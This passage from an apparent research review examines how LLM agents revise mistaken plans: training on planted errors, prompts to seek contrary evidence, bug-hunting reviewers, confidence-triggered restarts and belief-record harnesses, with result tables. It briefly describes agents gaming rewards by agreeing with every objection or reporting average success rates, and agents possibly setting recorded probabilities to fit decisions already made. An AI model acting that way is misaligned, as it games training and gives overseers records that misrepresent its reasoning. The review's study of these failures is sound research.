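Whether extra revision helps depends on how often the agent's original plan was right. Suppose 80% of an agent's plans are sound, and it abandons 10% of its sound plans and 30% of its bad ones. Assume for simplicity that it fails if it abandons a sound plan and succeeds if it abandons a bad one. Its success rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. If training makes it abandon 60% of its bad plans but also 40% of its sound ones, it corrects twice as many mistakes, but its success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 60%.

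Training on planted errors could make an agent too quick to suspect mistakes, because it teaches the agent to expect them more often than they really occur. If half of the training histories contain a serious mistake, and a warning sign such as a slow test is twice as common after a mistake, the agent learns that the sign means a 67% chance of a mistake. But if only 10% of real histories contain one, the correct figure is 18%. Developers can reduce this problem by including enough mistake-free histories to match the real rate of mistakes.

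Planted errors may also differ from real ones in ways a model can learn to spot. In Tsui's experiments, models that corrected simple planted errors caught few of their own. An agent could become very good at noticing inserted passages without getting any better at doubting its own diagnoses.

If a person provides the contrary evidence during training and is always right, the agent can also earn the full reward by accepting every objection. SCoRe's model avoided the equivalent fault in mathematics because training scored its second answers, so the model lost reward whenever it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A belief reward protects against this automatic agreement only if some of the training evidence is irrelevant or misleading, as it is in real runs.

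Rewarding an agent for stating doubt can also fail, because the agent can learn to report little more than the average success rate of its tasks. Outcome labels make this easy to learn because they give every step in a failed run the same label, including the steps before the mistake. The training algorithm therefore needs many attempts at one task to find out which step lowered the chance of success.

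### What a convincing result would have to show

The evidence would have to come from pairs of runs that look alike up to the setback but require opposite responses. In one version of the date example, the shop still shows the wrong day because the bug is in the storage code, and the agent should change its diagnosis. In the other, the bug was in the formatter and the rewrite fixed it, but the shop is showing an old copy of the page, so the agent should clear the cache and keep its fix. An agent that has learned to revise well should do better on the first version without doing worse on the second. Researchers should measure this by testing the finished work, because a model judging the record might give credit for sentences that merely sound open-minded.

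Researchers should compare an agent trained this way with one that has had the same amount of ordinary training on success, because *BODHI* and *ReflectPO* both suggest that better methods of rewarding success account for some of the improvement. Both agents should have the same number of steps to finish. Detecting an increase from 30% to 40% in the share of bad plans that an agent gives up would take about 350 saved runs for each agent, and researchers would need to repeat the training several times to make sure the result wasn't luck.

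Most of the mistakes used for training should be the agents' own. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes examples from runs where an agent tried one direction, failed, and then succeeded with another. It shows a model only the history before the bad choice and asks which direction is better, which tests whether the model can anticipate the failure earlier than the original agent did. It excludes cases where nobody could have identified the better direction before seeing the failure.

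Researchers should also vary how much of the history rests on the mistake. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does this for mathematics by cutting wrong solutions at every tenth of their length and having the model continue 32 times from each cut. With agents, researchers could restore a run at 5, 20 and 80 steps after the wrong diagnosis. Training would have reduced entrenchment if the trained agent's recovery rate fell more slowly over those steps than the other agent's. If the trained agent recovered more often at all three points but its recovery rate fell just as quickly, training would have made it better at fixing mistakes in general without reducing the effect of a long history.

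Finally, the tests should include kinds of tasks the agents were not trained on, such as web research after training on code. Jhaveri's smaller model more than doubled its success in the number game but showed no detectable gain with the machine, so improvement on familiar tasks is a weak sign that an agent has learned to respond to evidence in general.

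## Prompts, reviewers, restarts and belief records

Most people who run agents can't retrain the model, but they can add an instruction to the prompt, have a second model review the work, restart a doubtful run, or keep a record of what the agent believes and why.

One large study gives some reason to expect little from this. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated that the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in their research agents' success, and the harness for 1.5%. But they compared three models of very different ability with only two simple harnesses, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from a harness that changes how an agent handles evidence. They also tried giving agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results in routine procedures, but in harder tasks, such as identifying unknown ions, agents improved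 only when they were given nearly the whole record.

### Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two one-sentence instructions in their experiment with a wrong suggestion from the user. One told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from runs with the same wrong suggestion but no instruction.

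| Model | Search against: opened contrary evidence | Search against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened contrary evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
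| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

Telling agents to search for contrary evidence helped those that had been failing to find or open it. The wrong suggestion had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points, and this instruction restored 40 of them. Telling agents to read both sides helped the GPT models only about half as much, probably because that instruction covers only candidates the agent has already seen. An agent that searches only for the suggested name may never see another candidate.

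Even without the instruction, GLM-5 opened the contrary evidence in nearly every run that retrieved any, so its gain must have come mostly from how it used what it read. It gained more than the 21 points it had lost, perhaps because the instruction also made it choose a name more often. It had previously declined to choose one in about a fifth of runs, with or without the suggestion.

MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence but became less accurate. The right answer depends on trusting records from the time over later ones, so an agent that weighs sources badly may gain nothing from reading more of them. The instruction also applies to whichever answer is leading, so an agent that has already switched to the right name would start looking for evidence against it. Xiao and Yu tested neither explanation and describe these experiments as exploratory.

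The user's suggestion was wrong in every one of these runs, so the test favours any instruction to doubt it. The results don't show how many correct first ideas an agent would abandon under the same instruction. In the date example, looking for a page that shows dates without using the formatter would be a quick and useful check whether or not the formatter was at fault. But an agent that misread the page could abandon a correct diagnosis.

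### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

A separate reviewer can also look for problems. Kaddour and colleagues found that assessors reading finished patches were far too confident, so they gave the same patches to assessors prompted to look for problems, such as cases the patch didn't handle, before estimating the chance that it worked. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The cost of each review rose from 23 to 52 cents.

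One patch that failed was meant to add an identifier to the search results of OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. It put the identifier on the list of fields the software fetches. The ordinary reviewer noted that other identifiers worked the same way and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

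However, when a model is overconfident, lower estimates improve its calibration even if the reviewer has found no faults. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that didn't. A prompt that only makes reviewers more pessimistic should lower both sets of estimates equally, while one that helps them find real faults should lower the estimates for bad patches more.

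| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failing patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the new prompt lowered every estimate and added no information. A statistical correction to the ordinary reviewer's estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01 without a second review, although a developer needs runs with known outcomes to fit the correction. Even taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the run reduced the error to 0.32, almost as much as the bug hunt did.

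The Gemini and Claude reviewers seem to have found some real faults, but with about 100 patches per model, both differences could be due to chance. All three models remained overconfident, by 21 to 39 points.

A developer who rejects every patch rated below a fixed level would therefore catch more bad patches with a bug-hunting GPT reviewer, but would also reject more good ones. Kaddour and colleagues measured only the estimates, so it is unknown whether an agent would repair its patch after reading the criticism.

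Checking whether reviewers agree is a poor substitute for improving the review itself. Before the runs, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs in the finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Pausing to reflect or starting again

A harness can also respond to the agent's own doubts. *Last Step Matters* compared two existing methods of doing this on research questions.

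In the AUQ method, the harness checks the agent's stated confidence at every step. If it is below 80%, the agent pauses to reflect and make a new plan, and keeps doing so until its confidence passes 80% or it runs out of steps. In BrowseConf-Neg, the agent always finishes its run. If its final confidence is below 90%, the harness restarts the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. It allows up to ten runs.

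The researchers counted all the steps each method used, including those for reflection and repeated runs. For about the same number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers with both models and on all three sets of questions. Its accuracy also rose with each extra run.

Restarting probably did better because it uses confidence at the end of a run, when confidence better indicates whether the run succeeded. Halfway through, the agents' confidence was below 80% in 62% of the runs that later failed, but the paper's averages imply that the same was true of about half the runs that later succeeded. At the end, confidence was below 90% in 76% of failed runs and only about 17% of successful ones.

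Suppose each attempt at a question has a 38% chance of success, roughly the average in these tests. By the end-of-run figures, the harness accepts a right answer in 0.38 × 0.83 = 32% of attempts and a wrong one in 0.62 × 0.24 = 15%, and restarts the rest. With unlimited restarts, 68% of the answers it accepts will be right (32 / (32 + 15)), after about two runs per question. The real gain must be smaller, because the same agent is likely to fail a hard question again.

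Pausing can also interrupt a search that is going well. In the headmaster example, AUQ would have made the agent stop and reflect at each of the four searches that led it to the right man, because its confidence was below 80% throughout. A restart also removes old dead ends from the history, although this comparison can't separate that benefit from the others.

About 12% of restarts would discard a correct answer and begin the new run with a note against that answer. The comparison also didn't include a version that restarted regardless of confidence, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from extra attempts alone.

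A developer who wants an earlier warning could use an outside monitor, such as the one that looked for repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's runs. That monitor was a better predictor than the agent's own confidence through the first 90% of the run but a worse one at the end, when its AUROC was 0.81 and that of the agent's confidence was 0.93.

Restarting suits research questions because searches change nothing. After a coding task, the harness can restore the files from a saved copy, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email. If it restarts a task that included such an action, it should give the agent an accurate record of what the first run did, so that the new run doesn't repeat it. Checking before any irreversible action would be safer still.

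On command-line tasks, there is also less to gain from waiting. Between the halfway point and the end, the AUROC of GLM-4.7's confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.79 on these tasks and from 0.59 to 0.85 on research questions. The researchers didn't compare the two methods on command-line tasks.

### Writing beliefs down and retiring them

Prompts and restarts don't give an agent a lasting account of why it believes something. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built a harness that keeps one. It stores rules of the form

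C and A ⇒ Y

which means that if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen. A rule goes through this cycle:

1. Before each action, the system predicts the result. A wrong prediction, or a gap in its knowledge that affects the next decision, leads it to propose a hypothesis.
2. It tests the hypothesis against later events or runs an experiment, having fixed in advance which results would support or refute it.
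3. In most of the test environments, the hypothesis becomes a usable rule after it has held for at least two different objects in at least two tasks. The event that suggested it doesn't count.
4. If a counterexample appears, the system narrows the rule to the cases that still have support. It stops using the rule if too little support is left.

When the agent succeeds by following a rule, the system doesn't count that success as new support for the rule. This helps prevent the agent's own actions from being treated as evidence and the same evidence from being counted twice.

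Wang and colleagues tested whether the system would give up a rule that had stopped working. In their MiniGrid task, the agent has to unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. The blue key opens the door for the first 20 rounds. After that, only the green key works, and the agent isn't told about the change.

In round 5 of one series, the system confirmed the rule that the blue key opened the door. It dropped the rule within three decisions because the rule did not account for whether the door was locked. A corrected rule worked from round 6 to round 20 but failed in rounds 21 and 22, and the system retired it. The agent was succeeding again by round 24, and an experiment in round 26 established the rule for the green key.

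The table compares the whole system with the same agent working without experiments or learned rules to guide it. ScienceWorld is a simulated science laboratory.

| Tasks and model | Without experiments or rules | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld household tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 66.4% |
| ALFWorld household tasks, GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| ScienceWorld science tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7% | 64.4% |
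| ScienceWorld science tasks, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 71.1% |
| MiniGrid with unseen layouts, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 69.6% |

These gains are much larger than you would expect from the 1.5% figure for harnesses, but simpler methods can achieve some of them. When every method could look up what had happened in earlier tasks, EvoBelief led WorldEvolver, another system that learns as it works, by 4 to 10 points on the household and science tasks. Only one of those four differences was clearly larger than chance.

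Much of the MiniGrid gain came from running experiments, without which the agent almost never succeeded. When the system ran experiments and confirmed rules but never acted on the rules, the agent still succeeded in 57.1% of rounds, compared with 69.6% for the full system, because the experiments also moved it towards the goal.

Requiring independent confirmation made no clear difference. The success rate was 68.3% when the system could use a rule after a single supporting result. MiniGrid has no randomness, so one clean result is usually enough. The requirement could matter more where evidence is noisy, but this has not been tested. Experiments use up steps and can do damage in real systems, so Wang and colleagues suggest risk limits or human approval for those that would take many steps or could do damage.

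### Whether the agent acts on the written belief

In EvoBelief, the model that proposes actions never receives the rules. If a rule predicts that a proposed action will fail, program code can replace it with another action, and the model isn't told.

In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug and was holding it across the kitchen from the fridge. Without EvoBelief's rules, it tried to cool the mug from there, nothing happened, and it did not recover within 50 decisions. EvoBelief had learned from tasks with bread and lettuce that the agent must be standing at the open fridge. The code sent the agent there first, and the agent finished the task in ten decisions. The written belief determined the action only because the code enforced it, and the model itself was no more open to evidence than before.

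In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) let the model choose but hid the history from it. A program assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem and shows the model only the updated probabilities. Repeating an old diagnosis in the history therefore can't influence the model's choice.

The test used GPT-4o and a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two readings that agree, the probability that this door is safe rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 97%, and opening it earns about +6.7 points on average.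 The agent should therefore listen again after the first reading instead of opening a door.

With the computed probabilities, the model usually listened again, and it chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. With no record of its beliefs, it always opened a door after the first reading and was right in 32. But in another 25 games with the same settings, the model with computed probabilities was right in only 21, or 84%, so luck may explain much of its lead. On a larger task, breaking into a simulated computer network, the scores did not clearly differ.

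A third version of the agent kept notes on its beliefs in ordinary language, as many agents do. It also always opened a door after the first reading, and was right in 32 games. The researchers' software recorded the probabilities in its notes as 50–50 throughout. At those odds, opening a door loses 45 points on average, so the agent was not acting on the belief the software recorded. But the software also entered 50–50 whenever it found no usable numbers, so the notes may have been vague.

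The computed version needs a complete list of possible states and the probability of each observation. Few real tasks supply these. In the date example, a program that tracked only the formatter and the cache could never conclude that the storage code was at fault, whatever the evidence. Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned a test in which the model saw recent history alongside the probabilities, but didn't run it, so it is unclear whether hiding the history helped.

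In the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, from *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, the model both keeps the record and chooses its actions. It gives each hypothesis a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below. In one materials-science run, it proposed a textbook explanation at 50% and lowered it to 14% after testing. It then proposed a revised version at 58%, lowered that to 18%, and turned to a different explanation.

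The agent seems to be acting on its record, but it could also have chosen the numbers to match decisions it had already made. It decides for itself how far each result should move a probability, and it certifies its own computations as sound. Researchers could test whether the record affects its decisions by changing only a recorded probability in a copy of the run and checking whether the agent chooses a different experiment. The study also didn't measure whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions than an ordinary planning agent's.

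Weaker models often failed to keep the record up to date. GPT-5.5 settled every hypothesis it proposed, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 entered three hypotheses and carried out computations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.
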